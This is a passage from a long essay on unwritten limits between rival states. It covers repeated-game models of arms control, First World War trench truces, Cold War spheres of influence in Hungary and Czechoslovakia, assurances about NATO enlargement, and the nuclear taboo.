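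More forgiving strategies avoid this. Retaliating only after two apparent breaches in a row would make a single false alarm harmless, but a rival that worked out the rule could cheat every other period and average 4, while the forgiving state averaged 1.5. Overlooking some breaches at random is safer. With Axelrod's payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, a state can overlook about one breach in four before occasional cheating becomes worthwhile. Cheating once gains the rival 2 immediately but carries a three-in-four chance of losing 3 in the next period, an expected loss worth just over 2 today. If both states are this forgiving, a false alarm leads on average to three acts of retaliation before cooperation resumes.

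A government can also wait for better evidence before it responds. This reduces false alarms, but it lengthens the detection lag and so makes real cheating more attractive.

### Truces in the trenches

Axelrod's main historical example is the "live and let live" system of the First World War. On many parts of the Western Front, soldiers avoided shooting to kill as long as the enemy did the same. Axelrod relied heavily on Tony Ashworth's study of the diaries, letters and recollections of men who fought there. Units in most battles meet briefly and move on, but in the trenches the same small units faced each other long enough to respond to what the other did.

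Restraint often began with meals. Both sides brought up their rations after dark, and each had reason to leave the other's supplies alone. One soldier wrote in 1915 that it would be "child's play" to shell the crowded road behind the German trenches, but that the Germans would then stop the British from getting their own food. Lulls that began in bad weather also sometimes continued after it improved. Early in the war some units arranged truces openly, by shouting or signalling, but these became rare after commanders court-martialled several soldiers and punished whole battalions. Unspoken truces lasted longer because senior officers found it hard to tell who was really trying to hit anyone.

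The soldiers also took care to show that they were not holding back out of weakness. German snipers fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it. Artillery crews on both sides fired at the same targets at the same times. A German soldier recalled a British gun that fired so punctually at seven each evening that men could set their watches by it. This timed shelling looked like fighting to headquarters, but the Institute for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare* describes it as a way to let the other side anticipate and avoid the shells.

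When one side broke the truce, the response was often harsher than tit for tat. A British soldier reported that the Germans returned three rifle grenades for every one they received. Axelrod thinks these exchanges usually did not lead to endless escalation because the side that had started them did not respond with even more fire, and because many shots missed. Soldiers could also apologize for mistakes. After a German salvo landed while men from both sides were standing in the open, a German climbed back onto his parapet and shouted an apology, blaming "that damned Prussian artillery". The considerable risk he took must have made him easier to believe.

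His complaint about the artillery fits the theory well. The gunners were further back and less exposed to retaliation, so they had less to lose if the truce broke down. The infantry tried to make up for this by being friendly to the artillery's forward observers and asking them not to start trouble. Rotation also threatened the truces, since a battalion changed places with the one behind it about every eight days. The departing soldiers explained the local understandings to their replacements, who could then continue them.

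In Axelrod's account, raids ended the system. British commanders began ordering parties of ten to two hundred men to attack enemy trenches. They wanted to show their French allies that Britain was doing its part, and to improve morale. They were not trying to stop the truces, but soldiers could not fake a raid. A unit ordered to patrol no man's land could send headquarters a piece of enemy wire from a coil it kept for the purpose, whereas a raid had to produce prisoners or casualties. The side that was raided did not know whether another raid would follow, and the raiders did not know when or where the enemy would strike back. Headquarters also decided how large the reply would be, so the men in the trenches could no longer let an exchange die down.

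The statistician Andrew Gelman disputes Axelrod's use of the prisoner's dilemma here. Writing for Good Authority, he argues that soldiers were immediately safer if they did not shoot, and that commanders had to manipulate the situation to make them shoot. If so, soldiers had no temptation to cheat, and there was no dilemma for repetition to solve. He credits the political scientist Joanne Gowa with making the same point in a 1986 review of Axelrod's book. A commenter on Gelman's 2010 blog post *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years* replied that he had overlooked repetition, and that in a single encounter the soldiers would have done better to shoot.

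Gelman seems to be right that most infantrymen had little to gain from killing one particular enemy. But the soldiers' own accounts are full of calculations about retaliation, which would be odd if holding back had been safer whatever the other side did. A rifle grenade could bring three in return within minutes. When an attack is detected that quickly, the two readings differ little in practice, because shooting that is dangerous at once is much like shooting that brings punishment soon afterwards.

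Using the trenches as a model for governments raises a more serious difficulty. The high commands of Britain, France and Germany all wanted the truces to stop. The Allies in particular believed that equal losses would favour them, because Germany would run out of men first. The soldiers were therefore keeping a limit that their own states opposed, and it lasted only until those states found a form of fighting they could monitor.

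### Who should go first?

In the model's terms, two states in an arms race are already cheating. To end the race, one of them usually has to cut back first and risk the other not following. Downs and Rocke simulated this decision on a computer in their 1987 article, *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*.

In each turn of the simulation, two states choose how much to add to their arms or take away from them. The cost of an increase rises with its square, because industries and political systems struggle with very large ones. At the start, the race has been running for some time at the rate that suits each state best, whatever the other builds. The first state then has to choose a strategy without knowing which of three strategies its rival is following:

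- Under reciprocity, the rival repeats the first state's last change.
- Under continued build-up, the rival goes on adding arms at its old rate.
- Under cautious reciprocity, the rival answers a concession with a smaller one.

Suppose both states have been adding ten units a turn and the first now adds only four. A reciprocating rival will add four in the next turn, and a rival that ignores the gesture will add ten. A cautious reciprocator will add seven, halfway between the first state's four and its own previous ten. If the first state then also adds seven, the cautious rival will behave like an ordinary reciprocator from then on.

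Downs and Rocke tested seven strategies for the first state against each of these rivals and worked out which did best for every mixture of probabilities. They also varied the conditions one at a time, for example by halving the benefit a state got from its arms. The simulation included a bias in how each side saw the other's arms. Its size was difficult to choose, since they thought a larger bias would make tacit bargaining "almost impossible" and a smaller one would be "historically naive".

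The bias matters so much because it can entirely cancel a small concession. Suppose two states each add as many arms as they think the other added last time, and each overestimates by one unit. If one cuts its additions to four, the other adds five, and the first then adds six. They climb back towards their old rate although both believe they are only keeping level.

Downs and Rocke judged a conciliatory gesture by comparing the first state's payoff with and without it, both for a rival that would reciprocate and for one that would go on building. The gesture is worth making when the first state thinks reciprocity likely enough for the possible gain to outweigh the possible loss. Axelrod's simpler payoffs illustrate the calculation. Two states that are both cheating each get 1 per period. One decides to hold back for two periods, because its rival will not respond until the second. If the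 rival reciprocates and both then keep to the limit, the first state gains 17 compared with carrying on as before. If the rival ignores the gesture, the first state loses 1.9. The gesture is therefore worth making if the chance of reciprocity is above about 10 per cent.

That threshold is low because the loss is small. If a state that held back alone would be in real danger, so that S was −10 instead of 0, the chance of reciprocity would have to be about 75 per cent. A good opening gesture therefore has to be large enough for a suspicious rival to notice but small enough not to leave the state exposed. Garwin's scheme for disabling half of the American nuclear forces was meant to meet both requirements. The Soviet Union could have seen the earth piled on the silos, and the other half would still have deterred an attack.

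There is some evidence that such tactics work between real rivals. Downs and colleagues cite Russell Leng's finding that tactics based on reciprocity were effective between the United States and the Soviet Union.

### Patience makes bargaining harder

Fearon accepts that patience makes a bargain easier to enforce, because patient states care more about future retaliation, but he argues that it can also make the bargain harder to reach. States nearly always have several possible limits to choose from and disagree about which is best. A state that expects a limit to last for decades has good reason to spend years holding out for the version it prefers.

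In his model, two states must agree on one of two deals before they can start cooperating. Each prefers a different deal, but both would rather have either one than none. Each waits for the other to give in, and the delay hurts both. Once they agree, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the chosen deal sets the payoffs for restraint. More patient states place more value on getting their preferred deal, because its benefits continue far into the future. They also lose little by conceding later, because they care about next year almost as much as this year. Both effects encourage each side to hold out.

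Fearon gives an example in which winning the contest is 20 per cent better than getting the worse deal. If both states discount the future by 10 per cent a year, they agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time. This is the slowest of the model's possible outcomes. By the same formula, if they discounted the future by 1 per cent a year, they would agree within a year only about 10 per cent of the time, and the average wait would rise from one year to ten.

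States have a further reason to wait when neither knows how badly the other needs a deal, because a state can show that it does not need one by enduring a long delay. The states that suffer least from the lack of cooperation hold out longest and tend to get the terms they want. In an arms race, each side may go on building weapons that neither wants, to prove that it can afford to. Fearon suggests that his theory may explain the early Cold War arms race better than theories that consider only the fear of cheating.

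He also points to studies of negotiations in which governments seemed more worried about the terms than about cheating. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, for example, found little sign that fear of broken promises hampered economic bargaining at the 1978 Bonn summit. But the governments at that summit were friendly, and Fearon himself notes that this kind of evidence is biased. States do not negotiate seriously over limits they think they could never enforce. They may sign something vague or not bargain at all. The negotiations scholars can study are therefore mostly those in which cheating was already a manageable problem.

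Fearon's result about delay is also uncertain, because his model allows only two deals and real governments can usually propose something in between. He finds no clear answer in existing theory for bargaining with many possible compromises. In some versions of the theory patient states agree at once, and in others they still hold out. He adds that a focal point may bring agreement sooner. Focal points should matter particularly in tacit bargaining, where rivals cannot easily propose detailed compromises.

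### What the models leave out

In these models, each state is a single player with a single discount factor. Real governments contain people who want different things and expect to be in office for different lengths of time. A leader who faces an election next year may care much less about retaliation in five years than the defence ministry does. Fearon notes that leaders may also find it very hard to make a new offer, because they must first build agreement among government agencies and interest groups. Axelrod replies to such criticism that his theory does not need unified or even rational players, since a strategy can be a habit or a standing procedure. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that reciprocity can work, but it does not help anyone calculate whether a particular government has enough reason to keep a particular limit.

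The repeated prisoner's dilemma also assumes that every round is the same as the last. In an arms race, weapons accumulate, so a state that cheats for several periods may be much stronger by the time its rival responds. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models this. In each period, two states decide whether to build one unit of arms and then whether to attack. An attacker wins if its advantage in arms is large enough, and the loser disappears from the game.

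If conquest is valuable enough and the states are patient, both build arms until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. If an attacker needs twice as many arms as the defender, they stop at two units each, because three against two would not be enough. If it needs 1.5 times as many, they stop at three units each, and if it needs 1.1 times as many, at eleven. If an attacker is sure to win with the smallest advantage, or even with equal numbers, they never stop. If building up to a stable level would cost more than it was worth, they fight at the start.

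In this model, slower detection raises the level of arms at which the race can settle, but does not necessarily prevent it from settling. If a state could build three times as much before its rival reacted, both would need about three times as many arms before either felt safe enough to stop. The resulting restraint is closer to deterrence than to a tacit understanding, because each state stops building once further arms would no longer help it win.

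Conquest could also deny the victim of a breach a later chance to retaliate, and reciprocity depends on that chance. Axelrod's players always have it because they can never eliminate each other or leave the game. If a breach could win a prize that ends the contest, the victim might be unable to retaliate, and the cheat would have no retaliation to fear.

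## How did unwritten spheres of influence work?

After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union divided Europe between them and kept to the division for more than forty years without signing a treaty that gave each its half. Both denied having such an arrangement. Soviet troops crushed a revolution in Hungary in 1956 and a reform movement in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Each time the American government protested but left its forces in West Germany where they were. Scholars disagree about whether the two powers had a tacit understanding or had just stopped where their armies met.

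### Control and exclusion

Jackson (2019), in *Understanding spheres of influence in international politics*, treats the two features of a sphere, control and the exclusion of rivals, as practices that can occur within an empire or an alliance, so a region can be a sphere to a greater or lesser degree. O'Rourke and Shifrinson (2022), in *Squaring the Circle on Spheres of Influence*, limit both features to foreign policy. In their definition, the dominant power shapes the weaker states' foreign policy, whereas an empire also runs their domestic affairs. The dominant power may let outsiders trade there or promote their culture, but it does not let them draw a weaker state into a different foreign policy.

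By this standard, Soviet rule in Eastern Europe was close to an empire, since Moscow also decided which party governed. In *Spheres of Influence*, Etzioni (2015) would reserve "sphere of influence" for influence that works mainly through money and ideas, and suggests "sphere of dominance" where control rests mainly on force. He still counts Hungary and Czechoslovakia as part of the Soviet sphere, as nearly everyone does.

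Great powers have sometimes settled their spheres of influence openly. According to The China Story's *Meridians of Influence in a Nervous World*, the first recorded use of the term was in an 1869 letter in which the Russian foreign minister assured his British counterpart that Afghanistan lay outside Russia's sphere. The Cold War powers could not acknowledge theirs openly. Keal (1983), in *Contemporary understanding about spheres of influence*, explains that the United States could not admit to spheres because they contradict the principle that all states are equally sovereign. The Soviet Union claimed to intervene on behalf of socialism as a whole, which it could hardly do while claiming other socialist states as its own sphere.

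Two powers that cannot discuss a boundary have to learn about it from each other's behaviour. Suppose one of them puts down a revolt in a neighbouring country. The other condemns it but sends no troops, and within a year or two it is negotiating again on other subjects. The first power concludes that its rival will tolerate the same thing next time, and the rival learns how much the first power will risk to keep the country. Both then expect the next revolt to go the same way, and outside help for the rebels would come as a shock. Edy Kaufman, who compared the two superpowers' spheres in the 1970s, called this legitimacy by omission.

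*Beyond the Pejorative* (Hast, 2012) follows Keal's account of how this happened after the war. American officials privately acknowledged Soviet predominance in Eastern Europe, refused to recognise it publicly, and did nothing to oppose it. In March 1947 President Truman asked Congress for money to help Greece and Turkey resist Soviet pressure. Keal reads the speech as drawing a line, because promising to resist further Soviet expansion implied resignation about the countries Moscow already held. Poland and Czechoslovakia wanted to join the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for European recovery, but the Soviet Union stopped them. In February 1948 communists took full power in Prague, and the West did not try to reverse the coup.

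### Churchill's percentages

Britain had earlier tried to settle the matter explicitly. In May 1944, as the Red Army approached Romania, the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, proposed to the Soviet ambassador that Moscow take the lead there and leave Greece to Britain. The State Department objected to any such division, but Roosevelt agreed to a three-month trial. In October Churchill went to Moscow and passed Stalin a sheet of paper listing countries and percentages, which Stalin ticked. Eden and the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then haggled over the numbers for two days.

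| Country | Soviet share in Churchill's note | Share for Britain or "the others" | Soviet share after the haggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Bulgaria | 75% | 25% | 80% |
| Hungary | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Yugoslavia | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Greece | 10% | 90% | 10% |

This agreement was informal rather than tacit, since the two leaders had exchanged figures. But neither explained what 80 per cent of the influence in a country meant, or how it differed from 75. Schelling argued that unspoken limits have to differ from the alternatives in kind, and the same seems to apply to vague spoken ones. The agreement had a visible effect only in Greece and Romania, where the shares were so lopsided that they amounted to all or nothing.

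Greece is the better evidence that it mattered. In December 1944 British troops fought Greek communists in the streets of Athens. The Red Army was by then in Bulgaria, on the Greek border, but Stalin neither helped the communists nor criticised Britain. A few months later Moscow forced a new government on Romania. Churchill treated the restraint as reciprocal, writing to Roosevelt in March 1945 that he was reluctant to protest too strongly because Stalin could reply that he had not interfered in Greece.

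Elsewhere the percentages made little difference. Soviet troops had entered Romania and Bulgaria before Churchill reached Moscow, and they occupied Hungary soon afterwards. By 1949 Hungary was a one-party communist state, and Britain had no influence there. Yugoslavia acted independently of Moscow after Stalin quarrelled with its leader, Tito, in 1948. The list did not include Poland, the country the allies argued over most. The United States, which faced the Soviet Union across Europe for the next four decades, had not endorsed the figures.

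### Hungary, 1956

Eisenhower won the presidency in 1952 on a platform that included liberating the "enslaved" nations of Eastern Europe. In *Cold War, Détente and the 1956 Hungarian Revolution*, the Hungarian historian Bekes shows that there was little policy behind the slogan. A National Security Council paper of December 1953, NSC 174, contained no concrete plan to free any of these countries. In its successor of July 1956, NSC 5608, the council accepted that they would not regain independence soon and aimed instead for national communist governments less subservient to Moscow.

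That October both Poland and Hungary tested Soviet control. The Polish communists chose a leader whom Moscow distrusted, and Soviet forces began to move towards Warsaw. But on 21 October Khrushchev told his colleagues that they should refrain from military intervention and show patience, and everyone agreed, according to Malin's notes in *Working Notes from the Session of the CPSU CC Presidium*. The new Polish leader had promised to keep his country in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. On 23 October crowds filled Budapest, and Soviet tanks entered the city that night.

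Washington had few good military options. American troops could reach Hungary only by crossing neutral Austria or a communist country, and Eisenhower asked his advisers on 26 October whether Moscow might start a world war if it thought it was losing Eastern Europe. Short of war, he could have dropped weapons to the rebels, pressed for United Nations observers in Budapest, or offered to withdraw some American forces from Western Europe if the Red Army left Hungary. His disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, suggested assuring Moscow that the satellites could become neutral, as Austria had the year before.

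The Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, left neutrality out of his speech but kept the reassurance. In a draft of 18 October, before the uprising, he had already written that the United States did not aim to provoke revolts that superior forces would put down with bloodshed. On 27 October he told an audience in Dallas that the United States did not see the countries of Eastern Europe as "potential military allies". The State Department instructed Charles Bohlen, the ambassador in Moscow, to point out the passage to Soviet leaders. Washington thus told Moscow at the height of the crisis that it did not want to bring Hungary into its own camp.

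Bohlen's telegrams show how the Soviet side presented its position. The U.S. State Department's *138. Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* records his conversation with Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister, at a Turkish reception on 29 October. Zhukov maintained that the Warsaw Pact existed to protect socialist governments from any threat. Bohlen replied that he knew of nothing in its text to justify intervention inside a member state. Zhukov said that such action was "envisaged" in the pact, claiming a right that the treaty did not contain. He also expected credit for restraint, saying that the Soviet Union had ample forces to crush the Poles "like flies" and had not used them.

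The Soviet leaders had not yet decided to crush the Hungarians either. On 28 October, according to the Wilson Center's *Working Notes from the Session of the CPSU CC Presidium*, Khrushchev argued for a ceasefire and a withdrawal of troops, partly because he wanted to avoid complications like those Britain and France faced in Egypt. Two days later Bohlen reported in *145. Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that Zhukov had told him flatly that Soviet forces had been ordered to leave Budapest. On 31 October the Presidium reversed itself. By then Israel, Britain and France had attacked Egypt, and the Hungarian party was collapsing. Khrushchev argued that leaving Hungary would encourage the Americans, the British and the French. On 4 November the Red Army attacked Budapest in force. About 2,500 Hungarians died in the fighting and some 200,000 fled abroad.

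It is hard to show that Dulles's message affected the decision, because the Soviet leaders received it before they chose to withdraw as well as before they chose to invade. Khrushchev's reasoning on 31 October suggests he thought the West would respect the boundary only as long as the Soviet Union visibly defended it.

In a policy review covering May 1958 to July 1959, published by the U.S. State Department, American officials wrote that force, "including incitement to internal revolution", was "not in prospect" in Eastern Europe, and that policy now relied on gradual evolution rather than liberation. They noted that Moscow had tightened discipline throughout its bloc. The Soviet leaders had learned that they could use the army against an ally and face only speeches and United Nations resolutions. Many Hungarians, who had listened to encouraging broadcasts from the American-funded Radio Free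 Europe, concluded that the West had betrayed them.

### Czechoslovakia, 1968

The Czechoslovak reformers of 1968 also drew a lesson from Hungary, which had announced its departure from the Warsaw Pact three days before the final Soviet assault in 1956. Their leader, Alexander Dubček, relaxed censorship and promised "socialism with a human face", but insisted that his country would stay in the pact. His colleagues hoped that loyalty in foreign policy would win them freedom at home, as it had to some extent for Poland.

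Western governments were careful not to give Moscow a pretext to intervene. In July, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States was not involved in Czechoslovak affairs. West Germany moved a large military exercise away from the Czechoslovak border. President Johnson hoped to open talks on limiting nuclear weapons at a summit in the Soviet Union, which he planned to announce on 21 August.

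On the evening of 20 August Dobrynin came to the White House and read out a message saying that Warsaw Pact troops were entering Czechoslovakia, supposedly by invitation, and that the Soviet government trusted this would not harm relations with the United States. Johnson thanked him and went on to talk about the summit. He cancelled the summit announcement after his advisers discussed the news, and the arms talks began in November 1969, more than a year later than he had hoped. That delay was probably the most serious consequence Moscow faced from Washington.

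Zdeněk Mlynář, one of the Czechoslovak leaders whom the Soviet Union brought to Moscow after the invasion, later recalled Brezhnev saying that he had asked Johnson whether the United States still accepted the results of the 1945 conferences at Yalta and Potsdam. Brezhnev claimed to have received a reply on 18 August that it accepted them without reservation for Czechoslovakia and Romania. If this were true, the understanding would have been explicit. But the story rests on Mlynář's memory of what Brezhnev said, and Brezhnev had good reason to convince the Czechoslovaks that nobody would help them. It also fits badly with what Johnson did on 30 August, when he publicly warned against further aggression in response to rumours of an attack on Romania.

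Moscow then stated openly, in a *Pravda* article on 26 September, its rule that socialist countries had a duty to defend socialism in any one of them. Western writers named this the Brezhnev Doctrine. As Hast explains, the Soviet Union even claimed to have protected Czechoslovakia's sovereignty by saving it from counter-revolution. Dubček's hope had been mistaken, because loyalty to the alliance was not enough if the Communist Party might lose power at home.

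### Keal's unspoken rules

The political scientist Paul Keal made the fullest case that the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other in his thesis, *Spheres of influence in international politics*. He argued that each behaved as though it recognised the other's sphere, and he inferred from this a reciprocal understanding about what each would tolerate. His evidence was the Soviet interventions in Hungary and Czechoslovakia and the American interventions in Cuba and the Dominican Republic. In 1965 President Johnson sent more than 20,000 troops to the Dominican Republic during a civil war because he feared a communist takeover. Moscow denounced the operation but did nothing to stop it.

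Johnson justified the intervention as a defence of the whole hemisphere against communism, and Keal points out that this closely resembled the Brezhnev Doctrine three years later. The American and Soviet governments both claimed that a neighbour's choice of regime was the business of the group, and that the group's strongest member could act for it.

The cases imply some fairly definite rules. Each power could use force to stop a country in its sphere from changing camps or changing its system of government. Its rival could condemn this but would not send troops. Neither would admit that the other had any right to act. The international relations scholar Hedley Bull, who taught Keal, described such conduct as behaviour "as if in conformity with a rule", even though nobody has agreed to the rule or stated it. He added that neither power gave the other complete freedom in its sphere, since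 both kept up contacts in the rival's sphere, and that they changed the terms through competition rather than negotiation.

By 1983 Keal had become less certain that a tacit understanding existed. He wrote that one could have argued for it "with some confidence" a decade earlier. The Soviet Union had since invaded Afghanistan, and it was no longer as clear where its sphere ended.

### Understanding or balance of power?

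A sceptic can explain most of this without any tacit understanding. The Red Army occupied Eastern Europe in 1945, and driving it out would have meant a third world war. On this view, a sphere simply describes what each side found too dangerous to challenge. O'Rourke and Shifrinson take roughly this position, and quote the analyst Emma Ashford, who calls spheres "a measure of the practical limitations of a state's power". American officials reasoned similarly in their policy review after the Hungarian uprising. The review began from the military balance and did not mention any bargain.

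Both accounts predict that the United States would not invade, so the absence of an invasion doesn't show which is right. Their predictions differ for actions that carried little risk of war. A state restrained only by fear would do whatever it could safely get away with, while a state honouring an understanding would also pass up some safe opportunities, and its officials would worry in private about what the rival would do in return.

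Some of the evidence supports doubts that there was an unwritten rule against interfering in a rival's sphere. From 1949 Britain and the United States secretly sent armed exiles into Albania to overthrow its communist government, and Western radio stations broadcast to Eastern Europe throughout the Cold War. *Interests, ideologies, and great power spheres of influence* (Resnick, 2022) compares American relations with Yugoslavia after its break with Stalin and Soviet relations with Cuba after its break with Washington. In both cases the outside power cooperated with the country that had left its rival's sphere, so if there was a rule, it did not forbid benefiting from such a departure.

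Other evidence is harder to explain by fear alone. Stalin could have given the Greek communists weapons in 1944 at little risk. The United States could have stayed out of Hungary without Dulles reassuring Moscow. It also had a monopoly on atomic weapons until 1949 and a large lead for years afterwards, yet it never used them to demand a Soviet withdrawal.

The American interventions are weaker evidence than they look. As Keal noted, the United States had forces in Europe that could have challenged the Soviet Union, whereas Moscow had no comparable means in Latin America. Soviet inaction over the Dominican Republic is therefore weak evidence of consent. When Moscow did find a way to put military power into the American sphere, in 1962, it shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba.

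The end of the Soviet sphere is the closest thing to an experiment. In 1989 the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell one after another, while hundreds of thousands of Soviet soldiers who could have stopped this stayed in their barracks. *Understanding change in international politics*, an article on the revolutions, attributes the transformation to a change in the rules of superpower conflict. It rejects theories based only on relative power because the two sides' capabilities had not shifted enough to account for what happened. The collapse shows that armies alone did not sustain the sphere, but it does not show that an understanding had earlier kept Washington out.

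One exchange from December 1989 suggests that officials knew what the old rules had been. After fighting broke out in Romania, the American ambassador in Moscow hinted that Washington would not object if the Soviet Union intervened on the side of the revolution. American troops had invaded Panama four days earlier. The Soviet deputy foreign minister, Ivan Aboimov, declined and said the Americans could have the Brezhnev Doctrine as a gift.

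The evidence best fits a mixture of fear and shared expectation. Fear of war kept American troops out of Eastern Europe and would have done so without any understanding. The shared expectation developed in addition to that fear, and it probably explains why Washington tried to reassure Moscow and why relations recovered so quickly after each invasion. Private records could show how much the expectation mattered. Strong evidence would be a record of an American official rejecting a safe and useful operation in Eastern Europe because Moscow might respond with one in Latin America.

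### "Not one inch eastward"

As the Soviet sphere collapsed, Western leaders gave Moscow oral assurances about what would replace it. The Soviet Union still had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany and legal rights there as an occupying power, so West Germany needed Soviet consent for reunification. On 31 January 1990 the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, said in a speech that NATO should rule out expanding its territory east towards the Soviet borders.

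On 9 February 1990, in Moscow, the American Secretary of State, James Baker, asked the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, whether he would prefer a united Germany outside NATO or one inside it with an assurance that NATO's jurisdiction would not move "one inch eastward". Gorbachev said that any extension of NATO's zone would be unacceptable, and Baker agreed. The next day the West German Chancellor, Helmut Kohl, told Gorbachev that NATO could not extend its territory to East Germany. Kohl's foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, told his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, that the principle applied in general, not just to East Germany.

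Washington soon abandoned Baker's wording, because an alliance could hardly defend one half of a member country and not the other. The treaty on German unity, which the two German states and the four occupying powers signed in September 1990, allowed all of Germany to belong to NATO. It barred foreign troops and nuclear weapons from the former East Germany but contained nothing about any country further east. In 1999 NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic.

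The dispute is partly about territory. American officials say that the conversations concerned East Germany, and that nobody was discussing Polish membership while Poland still belonged to the Warsaw Pact. Russian leaders reply that nothing about the word "eastward" implies stopping at the Polish border, and Genscher's remark to Shevardnadze supports them. The dispute is also about whether the February assurances still counted after the September treaty. If the treaty replaced them, Moscow received what it signed for, but if Gorbachev accepted German unity because of them, they were part of the bargain. In 2014 Gorbachev supported both sides, saying that the leaders had not discussed NATO expansion at all, but also that it violated the spirit of the assurances he had received. The historian Mary Elise Sarotte, whose work Etzioni cites, found that the United States had made no formal commitment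 but had hinted at one.

Gorbachev did not ask for the assurance in writing while he still had troops in Germany to bargain with. Before invading Ukraine in 2022, however, Russia demanded a formal treaty against further NATO enlargement. O'Rourke and Shifrinson attribute the demand to a loss of trust that had made private assurances insufficient.

### Who gains from a sphere?

One argument for spheres of influence is that they prevent war between great powers by keeping them apart. If weaker states lie between two rivals, neither has to treat every troop movement by the other as a threat to its homeland. When rivals recognise each other's spheres, each also knows which actions the other will fight over, so they are less likely to blunder into war. O'Rourke and Shifrinson add that a dominant power can stop its clients from fighting each other, and that managing them takes up energy it might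 otherwise use further away. The dominant power can also trade concessions at the edges of its sphere when a dispute arises.

The Cold War offers some support. Bekes separates "apparent" crises such as those of 1956 and 1968, which did not threaten the rival bloc's interests, from real ones such as the Berlin crises and the Korean War. Etzioni similarly argues that the superpowers fell into wars where nobody had clearly marked the line. This reasoning is a little too convenient, since it is usually possible to claim after a war that the line was unclear.

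Some of these arrangements plainly failed. Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, in 1938. Stalin divided Poland and the Baltic region with him in 1939, and Hitler invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later. A sphere satisfies a power that wants security in one region, but it strengthens a power that wants more. Critics such as Hal Brands and Robert Kagan fear that Russia and China want more. O'Rourke and Shifrinson answer that great powers also clash without spheres, so the critics need to show that there would be fewer clashes without them.

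The states inside a sphere of influence bear much of the burden of any peace it brings. Imre Nagy, Hungary's prime minister in 1956, was hanged in 1958. Hard-line communists ruled Czechoslovakia for another twenty-one years. The Dominicans lost the freedom to decide the outcome of their own civil war. None of these countries took part in the understanding that governed them. Keal, quoted by Etzioni, wrote that spheres are "unacceptable" by international norms yet may limit the danger of war between superpowers.

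American governments of both parties long rejected spheres of influence in public, and the first Trump administration denounced Russian and Chinese attempts to create them. The second Trump administration has been more open about wanting one. Its National Security Strategy of December 2025 announced a "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy since 1823 of keeping outside powers from expanding in the Americas. In January 2026 American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Later that month, Walt (2026) wrote in *What Spheres of Influence Are—and Aren’t* that spheres of influence, which he called one of the most misunderstood concepts in international politics, were back.

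It is less clear that the understanding is back too. The same strategy made deterring a war over Taiwan a priority, so Washington was claiming exclusive rights near its own shores without conceding similar rights to China. That claim is closer to a red line than to a mutual limit. Washington seemed readier to bargain with Russia. In November 2025, American officials circulated a draft peace plan for Ukraine, which said it was "expected" that Russia would not invade its neighbours and NATO would not expand further. European governments, which had not drafted the plan, objected that decisions about NATO needed the consent of its members.

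## How long have unwritten limits on nuclear weapons lasted?

Unwritten limits on nuclear weapons have lasted from less than three years to more than eighty. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. The nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958 and started again in 1961. The United States kept to the unratified SALT II treaty until 1986. Washington and Moscow still keep, at least in part, the promises about short-range nuclear weapons that they exchanged in 1991 and 1992. States came to observe the first of these limits mostly without declaring it, while the other three rested on matching unilateral statements.

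### Non-use since 1945

The limit on use covers every nuclear explosion in war, however small the bomb and whoever the target. Nobody negotiated it, and American policy at first conflicted with it. In October 1953 the National Security Council decided that in a war the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". Governments have signalled the limit mainly by fighting without the bomb, as the United States did in Korea and Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. China also promised in 1964 that it would never use nuclear weapons first, and other nuclear powers have given narrower assurances to states without nuclear weapons. A 2017 United Nations treaty bans all use, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Compliance with the limit is easy to check because nobody could hide a nuclear explosion on a battlefield.

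In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999) calls deterrence, the usual explanation for this restraint, "either wrong or incomplete". Fear of retaliation may explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other, but it cannot explain American restraint before 1949, when no other state had the bomb, and it has trouble explaining restraint in later wars against states without nuclear weapons. It also doesn't explain why non-nuclear states have attacked nuclear powers. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. These attacks would have been reckless unless the attackers expected their enemies not to use nuclear weapons.

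Tannenwald's own explanation is a taboo, which she defines as "a particularly forceful kind of normative prohibition" (quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*). Her later book traces it through four American decisions: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. Some of the best evidence for the taboo comes from officials who disliked it. In March 1953 Eisenhower and Dulles agreed in private that "the tabu" surrounding atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed", so they already saw it as an obstacle, though they evidently did not share it. In a later article, *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald attributes the taboo's growth to popular anti-nuclear movements, Cold War power politics and the efforts of states without nuclear weapons.

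A simpler possibility is that nuclear weapons were seldom the most effective option. Scientists who studied their possible use in Vietnam for the Pentagon concluded in 1967 that they would give the United States no decisive advantage, and that American bases would be very vulnerable if the enemy obtained some too. Before the Gulf War, General Colin Powell ordered a study of nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops. He wrote in his memoirs that seriously damaging one armoured division spread out in the desert would have taken a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. This explanation is difficult to separate from the taboo, however, because officials who consider a weapon unusable will not look very hard for ways to use it.

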